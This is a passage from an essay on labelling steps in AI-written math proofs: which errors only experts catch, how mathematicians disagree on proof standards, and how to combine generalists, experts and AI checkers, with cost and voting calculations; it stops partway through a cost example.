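The referees' written reports are more useful than their grades. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the reports to build a test for AI checkers, with 24 errors located across 16 proofs. The test excludes one system whose proofs each contained many errors, and includes only solutions on which the referees agreed, so it may lean towards easier proofs, as *ProcessBench* may. A project that already pays specialists to grade proofs could collect better labels by asking them to quote the first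 passage they reject and explain why, and by keeping the disputed proofs in a separate set.

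## Which errors only experts reliably catch

A proof that spelled out every deduction would be too long to read, so authors leave some of the reasons to the reader. One student left out nearly all of them when trying to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The student wrote that n² = 3x for some integer x, so n × n = 3x, and "thus" 3 divides n.

The conclusion is true, but a labeler has to decide whether the last step earns it. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, describe three things a reader must do with such a step:

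1. Notice that it needs a justification. The student gives none.
2. Infer the unstated justification. Here it is that a prime number which divides a product must divide one of the factors.
3. Judge whether that justification is valid. It is, because 3 is prime. With 4 in place of 3 the same sentence would be wrong, since 4 divides 6 × 6 = 36 but doesn't divide 6.

A less expert reader can fail at any of these points. One who sees correct algebra followed by a true conclusion may never ask what connects them. Another may ask but supply a bad reason, such as "3 divides the right-hand side, so it must divide the n on the left", which would prove the false version with 4 equally well. A third may half-remember the rule as "a number that divides a product divides one of the factors", omitting the condition that makes it true. More careful reading would help the first reader, but the other two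 need to know some number theory.

Accepting a step is often easier than rejecting one. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians check proofs and found that they sometimes filled gaps by trying examples or arguing informally. This works when the step is true, because any sound reason is enough to accept it. If the claim is false, one counterexample is enough to reject it. A true conclusion with a bad reason behind it is harder to label, because the labeler has to work out which reason the author had in mind.

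### Undergraduates and mathematicians on the same proofs

The argument above is one of four purported proofs of the same theorem that Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, showed to eight undergraduates. Without help, the undergraduates did no better than chance at telling which were proofs, and they tended to focus on notation and calculation. They gave only 32 verdicts in total, though, so a true accuracy of 60% could easily have looked like chance. Alcock and Weber (2005) had a similar result in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. According to Weber, they gave 13 undergraduates a flawed proof and only six rejected it.

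Inglis and Alcock then directly compared 18 first-year undergraduates with 12 research mathematicians at one British university, using the same four arguments plus two others. The students had done well at school and had completed two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra. Everyone read the arguments on a screen that recorded their eye movements, took as long as they liked, and judged each argument valid or invalid.

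| Argument | What is wrong with it | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Undergraduates who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows that n² is one more than a multiple of 3, then calls it a multiple of 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | Assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which it was supposed to prove | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | Relies on a false claim about primes | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | Debatable: complete, but clumsily presented | 5 | 7 |
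| 3 | Debatable: the "thus 3 divides n" argument | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | Debatable: finds the integral of 1/x by an informal limit | 6 | 7 |

The mathematicians rejected the three clearly wrong arguments in all 36 judgments. If they caught such errors 90% of the time and each judgment was independent, they would catch all 36 only about 2% of the time, so their real rate was probably higher. The undergraduates rejected the same arguments 26 times out of 54. They rejected the debatable ones slightly more often, 28 times out of 54, so their verdicts gave almost no information about which arguments were wrong.

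This is the best evidence that some errors need an expert, but applying it to step labels takes some care. A student who rejected argument 6 need not have found the false claim in it, so the students' sensitivity to the actual bad steps may have been even lower. On the other hand, nobody had trained or screened these students as labelers, as a project would with its generalists. The arguments were also only a few lines long, and a mathematician who never misses a false claim in nine lines may well miss one in a much longer argument.

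### How the mathematicians read

The mathematicians' and students' total reading times did not differ significantly, and both groups spent about six minutes on the formulas over the six arguments. But formulas took up 55% of the students' reading time and 45% of the mathematicians', because the mathematicians spent longer on the words. In a proof, words such as "suppose", "every" and "therefore" express most of the logic.

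Mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movement was back and forth between neighbouring lines. The mathematicians spent half their time on an argument after first reaching its last line, while the students spent a third.

Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for unstated justifications. To test this, they counted how often each reader of argument 6 looked from a line to the one above and back. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a line needed a justification from the one before than where it did not. For the students the difference was 5.0.

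This fits the explanation, but the test is weaker than it looks. Six of the eight moves from one line to the next needed a justification. If the counts are totals, as they appear to be, anyone who goes back and forth more on every move would also show a bigger difference between those six and the other two. Eye movements also can't show whether a reader found the justification, or whether a student who didn't go back missed the need for one or saw it and didn't bother.

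### Whether training narrows the gap

A labelling project can easily fix careless reading but not missing knowledge, so it matters which one explains the students' mistakes. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, review evidence for carelessness. Undergraduates often believe they can understand a proof within 15 minutes and without working out any extra justifications. Selden and Selden's students also judged the arguments more accurately when given a chance to reconsider.

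The most promising remedy is self-explanation training, which teaches people to explain each line to themselves using earlier lines and what they already know. Roy and colleagues recount that Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) gave undergraduates a short booklet on how to do this. In laboratory and classroom studies, the students then understood proofs better and read them more like mathematicians. However, these studies tested understanding of correct proofs, and the gain may not carry over to finding errors in faulty ones.

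Asking generalists to spend longer is probably not a substitute for expertise. In *How do Undergraduates Read Mathematical Texts?*, Alcock, Kilbey and Inglis had 38 undergraduates read part of a graph theory textbook. The students took between 13 and 35 minutes, and the slower readers did no better on a test afterwards.

Supplying the justifications doesn't necessarily help either. Roy and colleagues gave one group of students a proof with recorded explanations and animations, and another group the plain text. Both groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but two weeks later the group with the explanations had lost 2.8 points out of 18 and the other group 1.3. Eye-movement data suggest that students with the recordings put in less effort when they weren't listening. A labeler who reads an AI's explanation next to each step might also put in less effort, though the participants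 in these studies weren't looking for errors.

A project could test the training by having generalists write a reason for every step they accept in a small practice set, then comparing their sensitivity and specificity before and after. The training should help with steps that labelers had never thought to question, but it won't teach them mathematical facts they don't know, such as that a rule about divisors holds only for primes.

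### Eight errors, in rough order of the knowledge they need

In the table below, "measured" means that a study tested people with different amounts of training on that kind of error. "Inferred" means that related evidence suggests the claim is true, and "plausible" means that only reasoning supports it.

| Error | What the labeler needs | Do experts catch more of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Care, or a calculator | Plausible that they don't |
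| Misread condition | A close reading of the problem | Inferred that they don't, in school problems |
| False algebraic rule | The habit of trying numbers | Measured for similar false claims in short proofs: yes |
| Missing case | A full list of the cases | Plausible, when the list is hard to write |
| Theorem used without its hypotheses | The theorem's exact conditions | Inferred: yes |
| "Similarly" covering a case that differs | The ability to write out the missing argument | Plausible |
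| Invented or misquoted result | The result itself, or the means to check it | Inferred: yes |
| Proof of a weaker or different statement | A firm grip on what the proof has to show | Measured for one short proof: yes |

Argument 1 contains an arithmetic slip besides its main mistake. The student turned 9n² + 6n + 1 into 3n(n + 2) + 1, but the bracket should contain 3n + 2. Setting n = 1 gives 16 for the original expression and 10 for the new one. A degree doesn't help in catching this slip. Pandit and colleagues told their *Hard2Verify* labelers that computation errors should be relatively easy to spot, but still asked them to verify integrals and trigonometric functions. The lower agreement on computation errors in the harder *MathDebugger* problems suggests that they were right to ask for these checks.

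**Misread condition.** Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 24 are divisible by 4 or 6. A model reads "or" as "and", correctly counts the multiples of 12, and answers 2. The right answer is 8. The schoolteachers who labeled the watermelon problem agreed fairly well on errors like this, so generalists can probably catch them when the problem is easy to understand. More training doesn't guarantee that a labeler will catch them. Roy and colleagues cite undergraduates who accepted a proof of the wrong statement because they hadn't read the theorem first. As a simple precaution, labelers could write down what the problem gives and asks for before they open the solution.

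A model may apply a false algebraic rule, such as going from ab > ac to b > c. The step looks familiar because it is valid when a is positive, but if a = −1, b = 1 and c = 2, then ab > ac is true and b > c is false. The measured evidence concerns a slightly different kind of false claim. Argument 6 is an attempted proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It includes the false claim that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. A counterexample is 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

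Checking this requires only knowing what a prime is, yet eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the argument. So they probably differed from the mathematicians more in habits than in knowledge. A generalist who has learned to test every general claim with small numbers might close much of the gap.

**Missing case.** A model's attempted proof that x² ≥ x for every positive x might state that x is at least 1 and multiply both sides by x. This covers the positive whole numbers, but the claim is false at x = 1/2, since 1/4 is less than 1/2. Pandit and colleagues gave their labelers an example with a similar gap between whole numbers and real numbers. If the proof of an intermediate result left out a case, the labelers had to mark the step that stated the result and everything that relied on it. If the proof as a whole left out a case, they marked its last step.

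Anyone can remember to check the positive, negative and zero cases. Listing every way to arrange six points and some connecting lines is much harder. A competition expert would probably do it better than a generalist, but nobody seems to have measured this.

One such error is applying a theorem when its hypotheses don't hold. For example, the function 1/x equals −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, and a model concludes from the intermediate value theorem that it must be zero somewhere in between. The theorem applies only to functions that are continuous over the whole interval, but 1/x is undefined at 0 and is never zero.

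To check a cited theorem's conditions and conclusion, as the *Hard2Verify* labelers had to, a labeler must know the theorem or be able to look it up. A generalist can look up the intermediate value theorem if the model names it. But "thus 3 divides n" names no theorem, so the labeler has to recognise that the step relies on one. The undergraduates' weaker search for unstated justifications suggests that less expert readers will often miss such unnamed theorems, but Inglis and Alcock didn't isolate errors of this type.

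A model may write "similarly" to cover a case that is different. For example, it proves that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for positive x by starting from (x − 1)² ≥ 0, rewriting this as x² + 1 ≥ 2x, and dividing by x. It then writes that the case of negative x is similar. But dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, and at x = −1 the sum is −2.

To check a step that skips an argument, which Pandit and colleagues call "hand-wavy", a labeler has to write the argument that the model left out. This is more like solving a problem than reading a solution, so people who can solve the problems should do better at it. Apparently nobody has tested this, although it would be easy to do.

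A model might invent or misquote a result. For example, it might write that, by Fermat's little theorem, aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, provided that a and n have no common factor. The theorem also requires n to be prime. For a = 3 and n = 4, aⁿ⁻¹ is 27, which leaves remainder 3. A graduate mathematician would probably notice the missing condition, and a generalist could find it in a textbook, but a misquoted lemma from a research paper is much harder to check.

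Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) found in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* that mathematicians sometimes rely on the authority of colleagues who have already read a proof. This is reasonable for a published theorem but risky when a language model claims to be quoting one, because the citation may be invented. The *IMProofBench* graders showed only modest agreement on invented citations, which suggests that experts don't always catch them.

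**Proof of a weaker or different statement.** Argument 4 starts from the statement that n² is a multiple of 3, sets n = 3m without giving a reason, and calculates that n² = 9m². This proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, so is n². No mathematician accepted the argument, but 11 of the 18 undergraduates did.

A solution in *Hard2Verify* contains a subtler version of this error. On a problem from the 2023 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equation held at one input, then treated it as an identity between polynomials, whose coefficients would have to match. But different polynomials can be equal at a single input, as x² and x are at x = 1. The labelers caught the error, while Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open-source AI checker, marked the step correct.

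A labeler needs little mathematics to see that a five-line argument proves the converse of the required statement, so this error could have come much earlier in the list. It is last because in a long research proof, a labeler may need to know the field to see that the statement proved is weaker than the one required.

### Flaws written to fool non-experts

One direct way to find out which errors need an expert would be to have experts write some and then show them to other people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did the first half, the writing, in *FindTheFlaws*. They hired 20 experts, 17 of them with relevant doctorates, for very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. An AI model drafted a flawed solution to each question. The experts then made the flaws subtler where they could, aiming to deceive a non-expert who had time to search the internet and use a calculator. They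 changed 165 drafts and accepted 33 as they were.

Recchia and colleagues didn't test whether these flaws would fool non-experts, so we have only the experts' opinion that they would. Experts can be wrong about how people read, including how they read themselves. One mathematician in Inglis and Alcock's study said she usually scanned a whole proof before reading it line by line, but her recorded eye movements did not match this.

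*FindTheFlaws* also includes 95 questions from mathematics and related subjects. An AI model inserted an error into a correct solution to each question, and the researchers checked and revised the result. They later gave an AI model both versions of each solution, labeled correct and flawed, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded error 93% of the time for these questions and 74% for the science questions. Where an error starts isn't always obvious, even when the error was planted and the correct solution is available for comparison.

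The programming results in the dataset are less encouraging about what experts can catch. Recchia and colleagues had programmers criticise AI-written explanations of whether a piece of code worked. One programmer's account of the problem matched another's 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. An AI model decided what counted as a match, so some mismatches may only reflect wording. But after reviewing common failures, Recchia and colleagues concluded that people often missed subtle errors in explanations with the right verdict. Experts in mathematics may likewise miss a bad step that leads to a true conclusion.

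Neither *FindTheFlaws* nor *Hard2Verify* reports how often people with different backgrounds catch each type of error. A project could measure this by giving generalists and graduate mathematicians the same faulty steps. Distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 90% takes roughly 60 faulty steps of each type, or 480 for all eight. The set also needs plenty of correct steps to measure false alarms. A project that can't test all eight types should start with missing cases, unmet hypotheses and unjustified uses of "similarly". These errors are common enough in hard proofs that Pandit and colleagues wrote rules for them, and no one has directly measured how well generalists catch them.

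## Where more expertise stops improving the labels

A more expert labeler improves the labels only if the current labels are wrong for lack of mathematical knowledge. Some steps are easy enough that a screened generalist already labels them correctly. Two labelers can agree about the mathematics but disagree about how much of it a proof has to spell out. Other mistakes come from tiredness, haste or the length of the solution. Even a very good mathematician may also be working outside their own field.

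### Steps that generalists already get right

High accuracy alone doesn't show that generalists are good enough. If 40 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a generalist who is 98% accurate may still have missed half of the errors.

An expert's ease with a step doesn't show that a generalist could handle it. Weber asked his eight mathematicians to think aloud as they judged two sets of arguments. The first set was the four short attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Six of the eight finished these in under ten minutes. Across both sets, the mathematicians accepted 77 claims only after working out a reason, and just six of those claims were in the short arguments. They accepted or rejected most of the other claims in the short arguments immediately. Yet Selden and Selden's undergraduates had done no better than chance on the same four arguments.

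The best evidence for this limit comes from *ProcessBench*, where labelers with doctoral-level training still disagreed over solutions to grade-school problems. This evidence is only indirect, because no generalists labeled those solutions.

### Disagreement over how much a proof must say

Weber's participants were research-active professors at a regional university in the southern United States. He told them that students on an introductory proof course had written the four short arguments. Their verdicts were:

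| Argument | Valid | Invalid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that n² is one more than a multiple of 3, then calls it a multiple of 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Complete, but clumsily presented | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| "Thus 3 divides n", with no reason given | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Assumes what it has to prove | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The professors were unanimous on only two of the four. The professor who rejected the clumsy proof objected to the awkward presentation of its first three lines.

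The split over "thus 3 divides n" is more revealing, because all eight professors found the unstated justification, which is that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. They were unsure whether the student was allowed to use it. One reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class had already seen this fact, so the student still had to justify the step. Another thought the argument was correct but doubted that it suited the course. The undecided professor said he would accept the step from Weber, but would need to know what a student had been taught.

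More knowledge of number theory would not settle this question, but a rule in the instructions could, for example one that lets solutions use any theorem from a standard undergraduate textbook. Without such a rule, the label depends on who reads the proof. If a project picked three of the seven professors who reached a verdict, the majority would reject the argument in six out of every seven possible panels and accept it in the rest.

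Eight people is a small sample. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When mathematicians who had accepted the proof were shown a reason others had given for rejecting it, most didn't change their minds.

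Most labelers kept their verdict after they saw the supposed mistake. This suggests that they had applied different standards rather than overlooked it, although people can also be reluctant to reverse a judgment they have just made.

A project that hires mainly applied mathematicians might get fewer "incorrect" labels than one that hires mainly pure mathematicians, even if both groups are equally skilled. Giving more weight to confident labelers could also push the labels towards the stricter standard, whether or not that is the project's goal.

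Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they regarded as atypical. Labelers may meet computer-assisted steps fairly often, because language models can run code or present results as if they had. Labeling instructions should therefore explain when a reported calculation counts as a justification.

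Researchers also disagree about what these results mean philosophically. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, argue that mathematicians vary substantially in how they evaluate deductive arguments. They draw largely on their own studies, so their argument doesn't independently confirm the 2013 result. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, argues that the 2013 data don't support the conclusion that proof probably has no objective standard. A labelling project doesn't need to resolve this, because even if there is one correct standard, qualified people apply it differently, and the project has to work with the labels they produce.

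Mathematicians agree much more about claims that are plainly false. Selden and Selden asserted that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about validity, but Inglis and Alcock point out that they had not tested any mathematicians. Later evidence supports the assertion for outright errors. All eight of Weber's participants rejected the two clearly flawed short arguments and a longer one that relied on a false claim about primes. Including the 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study brings the total to 60 rejections in 60 judgments.

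Roy and colleagues accept both that mathematicians don't always agree about which gaps are permissible and that they tend to spot false claims and proofs of the converse. These findings are compatible because a step can be true without being adequately justified. But a gap can be hard to distinguish from a false claim. One labeler may read "thus 3 divides n" as an omission, while another suspects that the writer relied on a false rule about divisors. The 60 unanimous judgments also came from fairly short arguments with glaring errors, so mathematicians may agree less about false claims in long proofs.

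Labelers' written reasons can show whether they disagree about the mathematics or about the labeling standard. If both labelers can give the same valid reason for a step and still label it differently, another mathematician would only add one more opinion about the standard.

A written standard doesn't remove every borderline case. Scientific American reports that some First Proof answers were on the edge of being acceptable with minor revisions, even though specialists graded them.

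### Mistakes from tiredness, haste and length

Suppose a generalist reads 85% of steps attentively and knows enough to recognise 80% of the errors in them. They would catch 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, of all errors. A specialist who recognises 98% of errors but is equally inattentive would catch 83%, and no amount of further knowledge could raise that above 85% on a single reading. A second reading, with independent lapses of attention, would raise the specialist's rate to about 96% and the generalist's to 78%.

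Weber's study shows that experts take shortcuts. His participants accepted 122 of 225 claims without explicit comment. In six cases they accepted a general claim because they couldn't find a counterexample, and in two they did so after checking a single example. One participant, while checking that every positive whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number, said that 6 was "2 cubed times 3". The slip was harmless because the correct factorization, 2 × 3, also fits the claim, but it shows that people with doctorates make such mistakes too.

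These shortcuts can make sense for a busy reader who trusts the author. Six of the eight participants said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they were more likely to assume a dubious claim was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that he would never finish grading if he gave every student the benefit of the doubt he gave his colleagues.

A labeler may make similar assumptions about AI models, trusting a strange step from a famous model but rejecting the same step from a weak one. Hiding the model's name should reduce this problem, although some labelers will recognise the model's style.

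Experts can also find the work unpleasant. One person quoted by Scientific American called grading an AI-written proof "kind of a painful, thankless task". The First Proof graders spent two intensive days reviewing dense proofs, which would strain anyone's concentration. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, though much of that is presumably waiting time.

All this evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show how many errors experts miss because they are tired or rushed. A project could find out by using its own hidden check steps to compare each labeler's sensitivity at the start and end of a session, and on early and late steps in long solutions. The steps would need to be equally difficult, because the hardest part of a proof often comes late. If sensitivity declines at the same rate for experts and generalists, shorter sessions would probably help more than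 stricter hiring requirements.

### Experts outside their field

Weber's second set contained four harder arguments, at about the level of an advanced undergraduate number theory course. None of the participants researched number theory, although it played a significant role in three participants' work.

One argument proves that an odd perfect number must leave a remainder of 1 or 9 when divided by 12. A number is perfect if its divisors, including itself, add up to twice the number. The first half of the argument rules out numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The divisors of such a number form pairs, each of which adds up to a multiple of 4. For 15, the pairs are 1 + 15 = 16 and 3 + 5 = 8. The sum of the divisors is therefore a multiple of 4, so it can't equal twice an odd number.

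This proof is valid and mostly uses facts about remainders, but only four of the eight professors accepted it. The others couldn't tell whether one of its claims was justified. Three of them gave no verdict, and one called the proof "probably valid".

Time pressure may also have contributed, along with unfamiliarity with number theory. The participants had 45 minutes for the whole set and spent no more than 20 on any one proof. Weber didn't test number theorists for comparison, so his study can't show how much better they would have done.

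The harder set included three valid proofs. Most participants ran out of time before the last two, so they read the three proofs 13 times in total. They accepted the proof in eight readings, reached no firm verdict in five, and never rejected one. All eight participants rejected the invalid argument in the set. These mathematicians sometimes failed to reach a verdict outside their own fields, but they never reached a wrong one. If they had been required to choose "correct" or "incorrect", some of the five undecided readings could have become wrong labels. Letting labelers skip what they can't judge, as Sun and colleagues did, avoids this, but it won't help when a labeler is confidently wrong, as some of the people who graded second in *IMProofBench* apparently were.

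Two participants described different ways of reading unfamiliar mathematics. One said that in his own field he knew many examples and counterexamples and had a good sense of which arguments would work. In other fields, he didn't trust his intuition and checked every step. The other said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just believe a step he didn't understand, at least if it was in print. Doing that would be dangerous in step labelling, because the steps he couldn't follow are the ones that most need checking.

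### What can stand in for expertise

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* includes a test of two possible substitutes, though with AI graders instead of people. Six models graded olympiad-level proofs from 0 to 7 with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table gives the average difference, in points, between their scores and those of the human experts:

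| AI grader | No aid | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. With a marking scheme, DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the experts' scores than o3 or GPT-5 did without any aid. GPT-4o also improved a lot but remained well behind the other models with the same help. So a good aid made up for much, but not all, of the difference in ability. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme improved only o3's result, although most of the differences between the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance.

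The experiment probably exaggerates how much a marking scheme improves mathematical judgment. The human experts had used the same schemes, so an AI grader with a scheme would match their scores better partly because it was deducting points for the same things. Closer agreement is useful to a project that wants consistent labels, but it isn't evidence that the grader found more errors. Human generalists might benefit from a scheme more or less than these models did.

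Reference solutions can also mislead labelers. Suppose the reference solution for the problem about n² separately checks the cases where n leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. A model instead uses the fact that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. A labeler who only compares the two solutions may mark the model's proof incorrect for leaving out the cases, even though it doesn't need them. The human graders in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* had instructions to credit other valid approaches, and they agreed on rules for unusual cases before the main work.

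Instructions may not be enough to prevent this bias. A project can measure it by including correct solutions that use a different method from the reference and giving the reference to only half of the labelers. If the labelers with the reference mark more steps in these solutions as errors, the reference is causing false alarms. Labelers could then record a first verdict before opening the reference.

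Computer algebra is most useful for calculations and for finding counterexamples. It can expand (3n + 1)² and immediately show the error in the first short argument. With a simple program, a generalist can also search for counterexamples to general claims, such as the false one about primes, and test far more cases than a mathematician would by hand.

But the labeler still has to know what to test. Weber's participants used what they knew about number theory to choose their examples. To test the claim about powers of 2 and odd numbers, one tried powers of 2, then odd numbers, then even numbers that weren't powers of 2. Another said examples were easier to use in number theory than in topology. Even a million successful tests can't show that a proof has justified a general claim.

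More time should help a labeler who knows how to check a step but hasn't finished. Weber suggests that his participants might have reasoned differently with more time to read, and some of those who couldn't decide about the perfect-number proof might well have reached a verdict. More time is less useful to a labeler who doesn't know which theorem a step relies on. It also won't settle a disagreement about standards, since most people in the 2013 study who saw an objection to their verdict did not change it.

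### A test for whether more expertise would help

The most direct way to find out whether more expertise would improve the labels is to have a more expert labeler redo a sample of steps, using the same rules and aids, without seeing the existing labels. An adjudicator then reviews every step where the two labels differ, seeing both labels and the reasons for them in random order, without knowing who gave which. The adjudicator decides whether the expert corrected an error or introduced one, or whether the rules allow either label.

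Suppose the expert changes 60 labels in a sample of 1,000. The adjudicator finds 25 true corrections, 15 new errors and 20 cases that the rules don't settle. The net gain is ten labels, or 1% of the sample, even though the expert changed 6%. If the expert worked at the pace of the first *Hard2Verify* labelers, nearly ten minutes per step, they would spend more than six hours for each true correction.

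Even that gain could be due to chance. If the two labelers were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time. One at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur less than 1% of the time, so it would be much stronger evidence that the expert is more accurate. Steps from the same solution aren't independent, so the sample should come from many solutions.

The changed labels also suggest what the project should do next:

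| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Few changes, in a sample with plenty of errors | The current labelers are good enough | Keep them |
| Many cases that the rules don't settle | Labelers have different standards | Clarify the rules |
| True corrections that the original labeler also makes on rereading | Lapses of attention | Shorter sessions or a second reading |
| True corrections that the original labeler still can't make | Missing knowledge | A more expert labeler or a better aid |
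| New errors concentrated in one topic | The expert is outside their field | A specialist in that topic |

To find out whether the original labeler mislabeled steps through inattention or lack of knowledge, the project can ask them to reread the steps whose labels were corrected. It should mix in steps they labeled correctly, or the request will reveal that something is wrong.

The expert may change few of the generalist's labels because the sample contains few errors. If it contains only 30 incorrect steps and the expert finds none that the generalist missed, the generalist could still miss up to about 10% of such errors. The project should include extra solutions that are likely to contain errors and report their results separately. The adjudicator should also check some steps on which the generalist and the expert agreed.

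## How to combine generalists, experts and AI checkers

Most large collections contain both easy and hard solutions. A project that pays experts to read everything will spend much of its money on steps that generalists would have labeled correctly, but it can't know in advance exactly which steps those are. A reasonable procedure has five stages:

1. Sort the solutions by level, by field, and by whether the problem has a known final answer. Look at the solution as well as the problem, because a model may use university mathematics where a contestant wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 4 did this when it used Weyl's theorem on an olympiad problem.
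2. Pilot each available group of labelers on a sample from every pile, and estimate the group's sensitivity and specificity for that pile.
3. Give each pile to the cheapest group that does well enough on it. For school-level solutions, this will usually mean two generalists working independently.
4. Escalate a step if the two labels differ or if either labeler marks it as doubtful. The written reasons show where to send it. A competition expert can check whether a list of cases is complete, a field specialist can check a cited theorem, and a dispute about wording should go to whoever maintains the rules.
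5. Have an expert reread a random share of the steps on which the labelers agreed, without seeing their labels.

*ProcessBench* also added labelers when the first three disagreed, but the new labelers had the same kind of training. Escalating a disagreement is more useful when the added labeler knows something the first ones don't.

The audit in the fifth stage is needed even when the labels look finished, because it is the only stage that can find errors every labeler missed. The audit sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of the accepted steps are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of the errors, while a sample of 150 has a 5% chance. If an auditor who misses nothing finds no errors in 300 steps, the true rate is probably below 1%.

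When an audit finds errors, the project should look for a pattern. For example, if generalists accepted three proofs that assume a minimum exists, the project should correct those labels and have someone who knows the relevant theorem reread every similar step.

### When several generalists can replace an expert

Suppose three people label a step and the majority decides. If each has sensitivity s and they make mistakes independently, the majority catches an error with probability s³ + 3s²(1 − s). Five people work in the same way, with at least three of them having to catch the error:

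| Sensitivity of each labeler | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A majority vote of five generalists, each with a sensitivity of 0.7, catches about as many errors as one expert with a sensitivity of 0.84. It also raises far fewer false alarms. If each generalist has a specificity of 95%, the majority wrongly flags about 0.1% of correct steps. But if everyone works at the same speed, the five generalists cost less than the expert only if each earns less than a fifth of the expert's wage.

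Voting makes labels less accurate when most generalists miss an error, because the few who notice it are outvoted. Adding more generalists makes that more likely.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose 60% of errors are easier ones, and generalists catch 90% of those and 40% of the rest. Their average sensitivity is 0.7. Five votes would raise it only to 0.72, not to the 0.84 given in the table, because the loss on harder errors offsets much of the gain on easier ones. The pilot should therefore measure sensitivity separately for different kinds of error.

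For hard errors, escalating every step that anyone flags to an expert works better than counting votes. With three generalists at a sensitivity of 40%, at least one will flag 78% of the errors. The expert would also have to read about 14% of the correct steps, assuming a specificity of 95%. But if sensitivity is 10%, all three generalists will miss 73% of the errors, and those steps will never reach the expert if only flagged or disputed steps are escalated.

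### Estimating error rates from the labels alone

Majority voting gives a careful labeler and a careless one the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each labeler's error rates without any gold labels. For step labels, it works like this:

1. Use the share of labelers who flagged each step as a first guess at the probability that the step is incorrect.
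2. Treat those probabilities as true, and calculate each labeler's sensitivity and specificity and the overall share of incorrect steps.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each step is incorrect.
4. Repeat the second and third stages until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 10% of steps are incorrect, that Ana has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98, and that Ben and Cara each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9. Ana flags a step that the other two accept. The prior odds that the step is incorrect are 1 to 9. Ana's flag multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.02, or 45, and each acceptance multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The final odds are about 1.5 to 1, or a 61% probability that the step is incorrect, whereas a majority vote would have accepted it.

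The Dawid–Skene method assumes that labelers' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. Shared errors break this assumption. If three generalists all miss the same 20 errors and a specialist misses none, the method will estimate that the generalists are perfect and that the specialist has raised 20 false alarms. This explanation fits the labels much better than the true one because, if mistakes were independent, three people would be extremely unlikely to miss exactly the same 20 steps.

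The method is still useful for finding a careless labeler among people with similar training. A project can make it safer by including steps that already have trustworthy gold labels and holding those labels fixed. The project should also fit the method separately to each pile, since a labeler who catches 90% of the errors in school algebra may catch 40% of those in proofs.

### What the different plans cost

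Suppose a project has 10,000 steps to label. School-level solutions supply 6,000 of them and olympiad proofs supply 4,000, and 10% of the steps in each pile are wrong. The following rates are invented:

- Generalists earn $30 an hour and experts earn $150.
- Everyone takes two minutes to label a school-level step and ten minutes to label an olympiad step.
- Generalists catch 90% of the school-level errors and 40% of the olympiad errors, with a specificity of 95%.
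- Experts catch 90% of both, with a specificity of 98%.
- Everyone's mistakes are independent.

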